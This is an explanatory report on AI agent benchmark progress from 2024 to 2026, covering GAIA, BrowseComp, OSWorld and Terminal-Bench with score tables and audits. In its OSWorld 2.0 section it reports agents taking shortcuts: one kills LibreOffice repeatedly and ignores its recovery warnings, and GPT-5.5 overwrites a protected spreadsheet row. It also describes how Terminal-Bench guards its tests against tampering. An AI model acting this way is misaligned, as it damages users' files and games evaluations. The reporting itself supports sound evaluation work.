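Scores that never went through the leaderboard deserve more suspicion. Steel lists the agent Manus at a self-reported 86.5% overall. Dupple's post puts Manus at 57.7% on Level 3, so an overall 86.5% would require about 92% on the other two levels. The 86.5% is more likely a score for Level 1 alone.

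Independent tests in 2025 gave lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 14 models in two general-purpose scaffolds on the public questions. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 64.8%, and cost $666 to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of that for $122, and GPT-5 scored 62.8%. The systems at the top of the official leaderboard are more elaborate. One of the two April 2026 leaders combined models from six developers, and CustomGPT.ai used Claude for reasoning and Gemini for images, with layers of checks and fallbacks around them. The 93.4% is therefore the score of a purpose-built system, and a single model in a plain scaffold may well do worse.

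### BrowseComp

GAIA's questions are tedious for people but rarely hard. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was designed to have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For each of its 1,266 questions, the writers started with a fact and described it through details that are difficult to search for. One question asks for a paper presented at a particular language-technology conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone given the title can confirm it with a few searches, but finding it may mean going through thousands of papers and looking up who wrote each one.

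When OpenAI gave the BrowseComp questions to people who had not written them, those people gave up on about 70% of the questions after two hours of searching. A high score on BrowseComp is therefore well beyond what most people would manage in an afternoon, while on GAIA it only matches what most people can do.

| Date | System (one agent) | BrowseComp | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | −3.94 |
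| Apr 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 0.65 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 1.56 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 1.99 |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 2.24 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 2.38 |

OpenAI reported its own models' scores, the last two in *GPT-6 Astra*. The Mythos 5 score comes from Anthropic's system card for the model, as R&D World reproduced it.

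The biggest jump in the table is between GPT-4o and Deep Research, which OpenAI tested at the same time, so it doesn't show how fast assistants improved. GPT-4o could already browse, but it was less persistent than Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to do research on the web.

Deep Research has a score on both GAIA and BrowseComp, so it can serve as a common starting point. After its launch in February 2025, the best GAIA score rose by 26 points in 16 months, and OpenAI's BrowseComp scores rose by 40 points in about 19 months. In log-odds, both rose by about 0.12 a month. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the GAIA figures switch from public to private questions and from one assistant to a mixture of models. BrowseComp scores also rose unevenly. OpenAI's models gained 17 points in the three months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, more than in the previous ten months.

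BrowseComp is now nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 scores 90.8% in OpenAI's comparison, and the tracker LLM Reference lists a Kimi model at 91.2%. With 1,266 questions, chance can move a score near 91% by about 1.6 points either way, so these two models are practically tied with each other and with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Several agents searching together

Groups of agents have the highest scores on BrowseComp. A main agent can give parts of a search to subagents, which follow their own leads and report back. The work divides well because one subagent can rule out a candidate without interrupting another's reading.

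| Model | One agent | Several agents | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |

A group of Opus 4.8 agents did about as well as a single agent running the stronger Mythos 5. R&D World gives both pairs of Claude scores, and Steel lists the multi-agent version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls Sol Ultra.

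Some of the gain may come from more searching, since several agents can open more pages than one. But Anthropic also measured time, and according to Natural20's newsletter on the system card, *mythos 5 just got released*, the groups scored better for the time taken than any single agent did. The 93.3% score came from a setup in which the main agent kept working while its subagents ran. Agentpedia adds that the largest time savings came on questions that were hard for earlier Claude models.

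An older and cruder way to use many attempts is to run the same assistant repeatedly and take its most common answer. OpenAI did this with 64 attempts per question and raised Deep Research's GAIA score from 67.4% to 72.6%.

### Gaia2

Several of GAIA's makers later worked on a successor in which assistants have to change things as well as look them up. Meta announced it in *ARE* (September 2025). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone with 12 apps, such as email, calendar and cabs, which an assistant operates through 101 tools. The benchmark has 800 scenarios, plus 320 modified versions of some of them in which tools fail at random or a separate agent runs each app.

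The simulated clock keeps running while a model thinks, and events can interrupt its work. In one scenario, the user is due to view a property with a friend, and the assistant must update the calendar if the friend later suggests another time. The grading program compares every action that changes something with the changes that human annotators specified, but it doesn't penalize the assistant for reading.

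GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best first score, 42.1%. That is also the latest top score, as Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had no entry newer than September 2025 when it was checked in June 2026, so there is no record of how the models of 2026 perform. But Meta tested models of different ages in the same scaffold, which gives some idea of the earlier pace of improvement.

| Gaia2 category | GPT-4o | Grok-4 | GPT-5 (high) | Rise in log-odds, GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
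|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 17.5% | 57.5% | 79.6% | 2.9 |
| Execution (making a series of changes) | 8.3% | 8.8% | 69.2% | 3.2 |
| Ambiguity (asking when a request is unclear) | 4.4% | 9.4% | 51.9% | 3.2 |
| Adaptability (reacting to new events) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 40.4% | 2.3 |
| Time (meeting deadlines) | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Overall, all seven categories | 7.4% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 2.2 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out 15 months apart, so the overall score rose by about 0.15 log-odds a month, similar to the pace on GAIA. GPT-5 scored 0% on tasks with deadlines because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was generating text, its score rose to 34.4%.

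Using multiple agents helped less here than on BrowseComp. When other agents controlled the apps, delegating more of the work helped Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, but did not improve Claude 4 Sonnet's score relative to the tokens it used. Froger and colleagues suggest that delegation helps only when the main agent sets clear subtasks and the agents pass information to each other reliably.

### Why might answers be easier than actions?

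Grok-4 answered most of Gaia2's search questions but completed fewer than one in ten of the execution scenarios, so an assistant that is good at finding information can still be bad at changing it. One likely reason is that a mistake in a search does little harm. In one execution scenario, the assistant has to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. If it loses track and edits a contact twice, it adds two years instead of one and fails the scenario.

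Assistants also have more ways to get a question right than to complete an action such as booking a flight. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 without a browser could answer some GAIA questions meant to require one, because it had memorized the facts it needed. Developers can also compare 64 answers to the same question and submit the most common one, but they can't do this with flights because each attempt would make a real booking. Short answers are also convenient for training because a program can reward them automatically.

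Grading may explain part of the difference. Checking whether an answer is "90" is unlikely to produce the kind of error that lowered WebArena scores.

Still, scores on questions don't always rise faster than scores on other tasks. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gaia2's execution scores rose slightly more than its search scores in log-odds, and scores for adapting to new events lagged behind both. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, BrowseComp scores rose by 0.91 in log-odds, far more than WebArena-Verified (0.09) but less than the desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified (1.21). More recently, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's BrowseComp score rose by only 1.1 points, partly because it had little room left to rise, while its score on AutomationBench, a test of professional workflows, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%.

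## How fast did agents improve at operating a desktop computer?

Agents completed about one in eight short desktop tasks in April 2024 and more than five in six in August 2026, overtaking the human success rate. They do much worse on longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, consists of workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and the best agents complete roughly 30–45% of them.

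### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

In April 2024, Xie and colleagues released 369 tasks that run on a virtual Linux computer with ordinary software, such as the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor and the Chrome browser. Eight tasks need a Google Drive account and testers may leave them out, so scores are often based on 361 tasks. The best model they tested completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The model mainly struggled with grounding, which means locating the right element on the screen, and with knowing how the applications work.

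Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024 using screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* page. That was nearly triple the 5.26% GPT-4V had scored under similar conditions six months earlier.

Most later scores belong to a separate series that began with OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, says it mainly changed the grading programs and rewrote instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions. XLANG Lab also moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. The new series includes some models from before July 2025 because the lab re-ran them.

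| Date | System | Version | Step budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | Best model in the first tests | Original | – | 12.24% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | – | 14.9% |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Verified | 50 | 31.3% |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 100 | 35.6% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 100 | 41.4% |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 100 | 62.9% |
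| Mar 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 100 | 72.1% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Verified | – | 75.0% |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Verified | 100 | 80.4% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | 86.0% |

OpenAI reported the GPT-5.4 score, and the other Verified scores come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard. The 2025 dates are the models' release dates. The Computer-Using Agent is the model that Operator uses.

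The five Claude models on OSWorld-Verified all had 100 steps and no separate tool for running code. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the score rose by 50.4 points in about 16 months, or 3.2 points a month. In log-odds, it rose by 0.15 a month, about the same pace as on GAIA and much faster than the 0.04 a month on WebArena in the year to February 2026. Progress was uneven, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 adding more than twice as many points as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

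Agents first passed the human success rate of 72.36% in December 2025, when Agent S3, a framework from Simular, scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. With Claude Opus 4.5 and only one attempt per task, it averaged 66.0%. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent reached 74.5% with single attempts in February 2026. In the same month, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on Xie and colleagues' benchmark, according to LLM Stats, and GPT-5.4 followed with 75.0% in March. In April, Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 became the first single models to pass the human rate on the official leaderboard.

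By the summer of 2026, OSWorld-Verified no longer separated the strongest models well. A table in R&D World lists the companies' own June scores as 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The officially verified score for Fable 5 is within a point of Anthropic's figure, which is some evidence that such reports are reliable. But with 361 tasks, chance can move a score near 85% by almost four points either way. OpenAI's September release table for GPT-6 Astra listed OSWorld 2.0 instead of OSWorld-Verified.

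### What survives Epoch AI's audit?

Epoch AI reviewed every task in a repaired version of OSWorld. Most need fewer than ten actions, and about 12% need more than 20. A typical task, such as filling the background of an open image with green, takes six. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice English exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out simple, realistic operations in open-source software. Most of these would be one part of a larger job.

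Terminal-only tasks make up 15% of the benchmark, and tasks where a script can replace much of the clicking make up another 30%. Agents do use scripts. For example, Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a Python package for editing spreadsheets, although its scaffold included no tool for running code.

Scripts cannot account for the whole rise, however. Even if Claude Fable 5 completed every task in that 45%, it must also have completed about 75% of the remaining tasks, which do depend on the graphical interface, to reach 86%. The best model of April 2024 completed at most about 22% of those remaining tasks. Performance on graphical tasks probably improved more than this worst case suggests, though the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark.

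Repairs to the tasks cannot explain most of the rise either. XLANG Lab ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the version repaired in July 2025, so the 50.4 points gained since then do not include the effect of that update. Later changes affected about 10% of the instructions. Even if every one had turned a failure into a success, about 40 points of the gain would remain.

Other faults make small differences between scores hard to interpret. Besides the tasks with serious errors, about 10% depend on live websites. In one of these, the agent must use TripAdvisor to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The grading program looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

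An agent that scores 86% has improved greatly on its predecessors, but it may not operate a computer better than the students who scored 72%. One instruction asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. It doesn't make clear whether to move the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are in groups. One of Epoch AI's reviewers considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. An agent that guesses well gains points without being any better at using software. The tasks and expected results are also public, so models may have encountered them in training. Epoch AI rates that risk as medium and knows of no agent that looked up the answers during a test.

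### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

*OSWorld 2.0* replaced these short operations with 108 complete workflows. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original benchmark, and nearly 70% take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on average, compared with about 30 on the original. XLANG Lab built or adapted 31 websites for the test, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services, and hosts them itself so that outside changes cannot break the tasks. Other tasks involve specialist software for video editing, music notation or mechanical design.

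In one task, a user wants to claim expenses for a conference and a talk at Stanford. One agent's attempt took 493 steps:

1. It read the reimbursement policy to find the right account code for each kind of expense.
2. It collected flight and accommodation receipts from the user's email and checked them against bank transactions.
3. It opened an old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which were not in the instruction or the emails.
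4. It wrote a script that assembled three supporting documents.
5. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and submitted the claim.

The agent earned a partial score of 0.76, but the attempt counted as a failure in the binary score because the agent got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments.

In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent must fill in a purchase-order form according to rules a manager posted in the team chat. Later messages allow an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will fill in the form incorrectly.

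Six tasks require the agent to notice a problem and ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and can reveal only the facts set for that task. In a visa application, for instance, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should ask for a new certificate before submitting the form.

An agent can satisfy a task's checkpoints in any order because the grading program checks only the final state. A language model answers yes-or-no questions for checkpoints that a program cannot judge, such as the look of an edited image. These checkpoints account for 11.5% of the total score. In a test on 20 tasks, the model used for the main results agreed with people on 98.5% of them. Before the release, two people worked through each task to check that it was solvable.

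### Finished and unfinished work

The first results, from June 2026, show how much of each agent's partial score came from tasks it did not finish. Every agent below could take up to 500 steps and ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score | Average progress on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72 |
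| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2 |

The first three could send several actions at once. The fourth column is the partial score minus the binary score, divided by the share of tasks left unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got almost equally far on the tasks they failed, but Opus 4.8 completed over 50% more tasks. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt and succeeded about one time in five, so each completed workflow cost about $350, compared with just under $200 for GPT-5.5.

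Epoch AI charts the binary score, while Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score because it distinguishes them better. The binary score is closer to what a user needs, since someone still has to correct an expense claim with a wrong allowance. However, some failed attempts would save a person time.

The step budget also affects how models compare. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. Claude Opus 4.7, limited to one action per step, scores 20.3%, 39.8% and 49.1% with the same three budgets, so GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 26.4 percentage points at 150 steps to 0.4 at 500.

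### Longer tasks, fewer completions

Two annotators estimated how long each workflow would take a skilled person. The researchers then compared binary scores across five ranges of length.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
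| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these four agents completed any of the longest tasks. But that group has only 17 tasks, so an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail them all about one time in six. The results also predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Task length accounts for only part of the difficulty of OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which typically take a person about two minutes, but only 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take less than 45 minutes. Small errors compound over hundreds of steps, and an agent fails an OSWorld 2.0 task if it misses a single checkpoint.

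Some tasks are also easy for people but hard for agents. The agents' average partial score was above 70% on only 11% of the tasks that a person can finish within half an hour, and below 30% on 44% of them. One example is a hotel-booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person would follow the button with the mouse.

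### Why the long workflows fail

Grounding, the main problem in 2024, had become less of an obstacle. The researchers found grounding problems in 20% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's. About 85% of each model's attempts ended in a plausible or partly complete state that did not meet the exact requirements. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels, which people then checked, and an attempt could have more than one. Newer models have improved further at grounding. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements on the screens of professional software, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

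Agents often stopped too early. GPT-5.5 ended 83% of its attempts with important work missing or unchecked, and ran short of steps or time in only 1%. This probably explains why a larger budget helped it so little. Claude Opus 4.7 also stopped early in most attempts, but it ran short of steps or time in 24%. In all the models studied, recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of the activity.

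Two capable models failed the purchase-order task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval that arrived late. In another task, agents had to recreate a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. Their brackets looked right but had incorrect geometry, and one 202-step attempt earned a partial score of 0.35.

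Scripts make these results harder to interpret, as they did on the first benchmark. In a task that involves playing Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so its score doesn't show whether it could react in time from screenshots. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of the 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45. A few shortcuts caused or risked damage. For example, one agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings to keep going.

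### Results since June 2026

Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by the data company Snorkel AI, with a binary score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. That would mean the best binary score more than doubled within months. But the leaderboard also lists a second Opus 5 run at the same maximum effort, with scores of 31.4% and 68.3%, and does not explain the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower result as Snorkel AI's own run.

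The higher binary score, 44.33%, does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it could be 43 out of 97 or an average over several runs. If 11 tasks were missing and counted as failures, the score would be 39.8%. Anthropic's own partial score for Opus 5, averaged over five runs, was 70.6%, which is closer to the lower result. The share of tasks completed therefore likely rose from about 21% to at least 31%, but the full rise to 44% is less certain.

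Changes to the benchmark add to the uncertainty. The June results used the June 24 release, and a second release on August 8 altered tasks and grading. XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within the same release.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and presented computer use as one of its most important advances (Fortune, 2026). The company reports a score of 72.6% on the August release of OSWorld 2.0. This score includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so it cannot be compared with the binary scores of 20.6% and 44.3%, or with the similar human success rate of 72.36% on the original OSWorld.

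The table shows the main results that Steel.dev had collected by late November 2026.

| System | Tasks | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | Release not stated | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline subset | 72.6% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | August release, offline subset | 70.5% | – |
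| Gemini 4 Argon | August release, offline subset; best of three runs | 69.2% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | August release | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August release, offline subset | 65.7% | – |

The three systems with both scores completed 28% to 42% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's binary score may well be in the same range, though the offline tasks could be easier or harder than the rest.

On the offline subset, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below GPT-6 Astra. The best partial scores had risen from 54.8% in June to about 70% by the end of the summer, but later comparable results improved little on that. Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 scores for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel AI lists them at 46.9% and 47.5%, respectively, on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional tasks. That benchmark is a weaker test of desktop skills because only about a third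 of its public tasks mainly use graphical software.

Speed improved more clearly. In OpenAI's simulations on the offline tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

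## How fast did agents improve at working through a command line?

Agents have improved quickly on Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for command-line work, but its tasks have changed too often for scores to be compared across versions. The top score on version 2.0 rose from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026. On the harder version 3.0, released that summer, the best agent completed 34.4% of the tasks. By late November, the top score on version 4.1 was 71.2%.

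### One task, from instruction to tests

On a command line, or terminal, people type commands and the computer replies in text. Programmers and scientists use it to install software, process data and manage servers. A Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container (a small computer system isolated from the rest of the machine), a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

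In one task from version 1.0, the agent is instructed to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of light intensity that scientists use to identify materials. It can look at the file of measurements in the container, write a short program to fit the curves, run it and save the results. When the agent stops, a script tests the saved results.

The task is difficult because the file lists wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually give the positions of these peaks as wavenumbers, in inverse centimetres. The Terminal-Bench team's launch announcement describes an agent that looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumbers without converting the data. Its program ran without an error but returned impossible values, such as negative peak heights. The agent said it was checking whether the results made sense but still missed the problem.

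Terminal-Bench uses a binary score, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set, according to Epoch AI.

### Why text commands came before screens

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) included 144 tasks in its main test that language models had to complete in a terminal, each expected to take about eight turns. Some were questions, such as how many users have a home folder outside the usual place, and others required a change, such as making a set of files read-only. GPT-4 succeeded on 42.4%, GPT-3.5 on 32.6% and Claude 2 on 18.1%, while no open-weight model exceeded 15.3%. Across all 27 models, three quarters of the attempts ended normally but the average success rate was only 10.8%, so most failures came from wrong results and fewer from running out of turns.

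*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 200 tasks built from an older collection of shell commands. The grading program ran a reference command and compared the resulting output and file changes with the agent's. GPT-4 succeeded on 34.0% of tasks when limited to one response, and on 48.5% when it could see the output and try again for up to ten turns.

The second figure is inflated because the test stopped as soon as the grading program awarded full marks, so the model never had to determine whether it had finished. GPT-3.5 scored 46.5% under this rule, but only 20.5% with a different prompt that let it decide when to stop.

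Even so, these scores were high for the time. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks in the same year, and GPT-4V, working from screenshots, completed 5.26% of OSWorld's in 2024. Terminals suit language models because commands and replies are both text, which the models mainly learned from. A command also names the file it acts on, so the model doesn't have to find a button in an image. If the command fails, the computer often returns an error message that explains why. Liu and colleagues chose text-only environments partly because many models at the time could not process images.

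Text cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also received web pages as text in WebArena. The early terminal tasks were also short, and each one in *InterCode* had a one-line reference solution. Models also struggled with terminal programs that work more like a graphical interface. When GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it opened a text editor inside the terminal, failed to operate it properly, and gave up without trying another tool.

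### From version 1.0 to 2.1

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research nonprofit, lead Terminal-Bench, and outside contributors write many of its tasks. The table gives an early and a later top score for each version where both are available.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Early top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% (Claude Opus 4) | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 64.9% (late 2025) | 82.0% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
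| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4% (GPT-5.5) | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| 3.0 | Summer 2026 | 74 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | By September 2026 | 66 | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| 4.1 | By late November 2026 | – | – | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion) |

Terminal-Bench (2025) reported the score for Claude Opus 4. The version 2.0 scores come from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, which copies the official leaderboard. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's score on version 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists the later scores for the newer versions. It shows Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8% on version 4.1, behind Copilot Fusion.

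Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced version 1.0 after six months because agents were improving and some tasks had proved unreliable, according to Merrill and Shaw (2025) in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. One task was to download a YouTube video, but YouTube's defences against bots changed so often that a solution could work one day and fail the next. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page says the makers dropped such tasks along with the easiest ones, and chose the new set to keep the best models' scores below 50%.

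That margin soon disappeared. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the top score on 2.0 rose by 17 points, or 0.90 in log-odds. That is about 0.15 to 0.23 log-odds a month, depending on the exact starting date, which is at least as fast as on GAIA or OSWorld-Verified.

Faulty tasks were partly responsible for holding down agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's release notes for version 2.1 (2026), nine tasks relied on outside software or services that had changed, and another eight did not allow enough time, memory or computing power for a valid solution to finish reliably. In other tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the dialect of another database system.

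Across the 14 combinations of model and scaffold that Snorkel AI compares before and after the repairs, scores rose by an average of 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%, or 0.53 in log-odds. The top score on 2.0 had taken roughly two to four months to rise that much. The order of the agents changed little, though. Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents, where 1 would mean an identical order.

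Scores on 2.1 then bunched together. By September, the top five entries on Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, with margins of error of up to 1.9 points. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which reports separate tests, shows Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol within two points of each other. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### What changed between 2.1 and 3.0

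Version 3.0 spread the models' scores out again. The Terminal-Bench team published scores for six models on both versions. The last column shows how much each model's log-odds fell.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.63 |
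| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.84 |

On version 2.1, Fable 5 was 4.5 points ahead of Grok 4.5, and their margins of error overlapped. On version 3.0, Fable 5 was 16 points ahead and completed almost twice as many tasks as Grok 4.5, which fell from second place to fourth. Version 3.0 has only 74 tasks, so chance could explain several points of that gap, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

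The two models therefore differed much more than their near-equal scores on 2.1 suggested. One reason is that both could already do most of the 2.1 tasks, which left few to separate them. This doesn't seem to be the only reason, because converting the scores to log-odds should have removed most of that effect, yet the gap in log-odds still grew from 0.30 to 0.86.

The new tasks also require different skills. Version 3.0 covers seven domains, and agents have to produce chip designs, music scores, mechanical drawings and formal proofs as well as ordinary code. Grok 4.5 may be nearly as good as Fable 5 at the older kinds of task but much weaker at some of the new ones. The overall scores don't show how much of the gap comes from harder tasks and how much from new subjects.

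### How a task gets into the benchmark

For version 3.0, a contributor first proposed each task, which a language model and a human reviewer screened. Once the contributor had built it, the team ran automated checks and three kinds of trial: a strong agent attempted the task, a script ran the reference solution, and another agent tried to cheat. Subject experts then judged whether the work was realistic and whether the tests matched the instruction.

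The team also moved the tests to a separate container. When the agent finishes, the system copies its files there for grading, so the agent cannot pass by tampering with the tests. Agents may use the internet, but their instructions forbid them from looking for solutions to the specific task. The team calls this "surprisingly effective".

A reviewer writing for Snorkel AI describes a small number of tasks that passed every check before launch but could not be solved as written. Some had tests that didn't match the instructions, and others had time limits too short for the work.

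In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two triggered model refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, so strong models now rarely run out of time.

These changes did not affect all models equally. Claude Fable 5 scores 34.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.6% on Snorkel AI's list for 3.0, but they score 44.5% and 37.3% in OpenAI's table for 4.0. Fable 5 went from half a point behind to seven points ahead, although neither model had changed. Differences in how the tests were run may explain some of this shift.

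Careful selection also makes a benchmark less representative, because reviewers favour tasks that are hard for agents and easy to check, and much everyday terminal work is neither. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, argues that tasks in existing tests often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not show that an agent is reliable at routine jobs.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

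Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark to Terminal-Bench, shows how quickly a new set of hard tasks can become easier for agents. Its first version, 0.1, came out in August 2026 with 70 tasks from five areas of science. The tasks include reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and proving theorems. According to the Terminal-Bench team, researchers submitted 920 proposals and reviewers approved 464. Contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and fewer than one in five were included.

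Claude Opus 5 had the best initial score, 30.0%. On September 3, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard later listed the model at 68.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reached 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra's run also cost less than Claude Opus 5's, about $5,000 compared with about $7,000, although Astra completed more than twice as many tasks.

How reviewers chose the tasks probably exaggerates this jump. They rejected tasks that the best existing systems solved easily and calibrated the set against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which left tasks on which those two models happened to do badly. A new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would have scored higher than they did.

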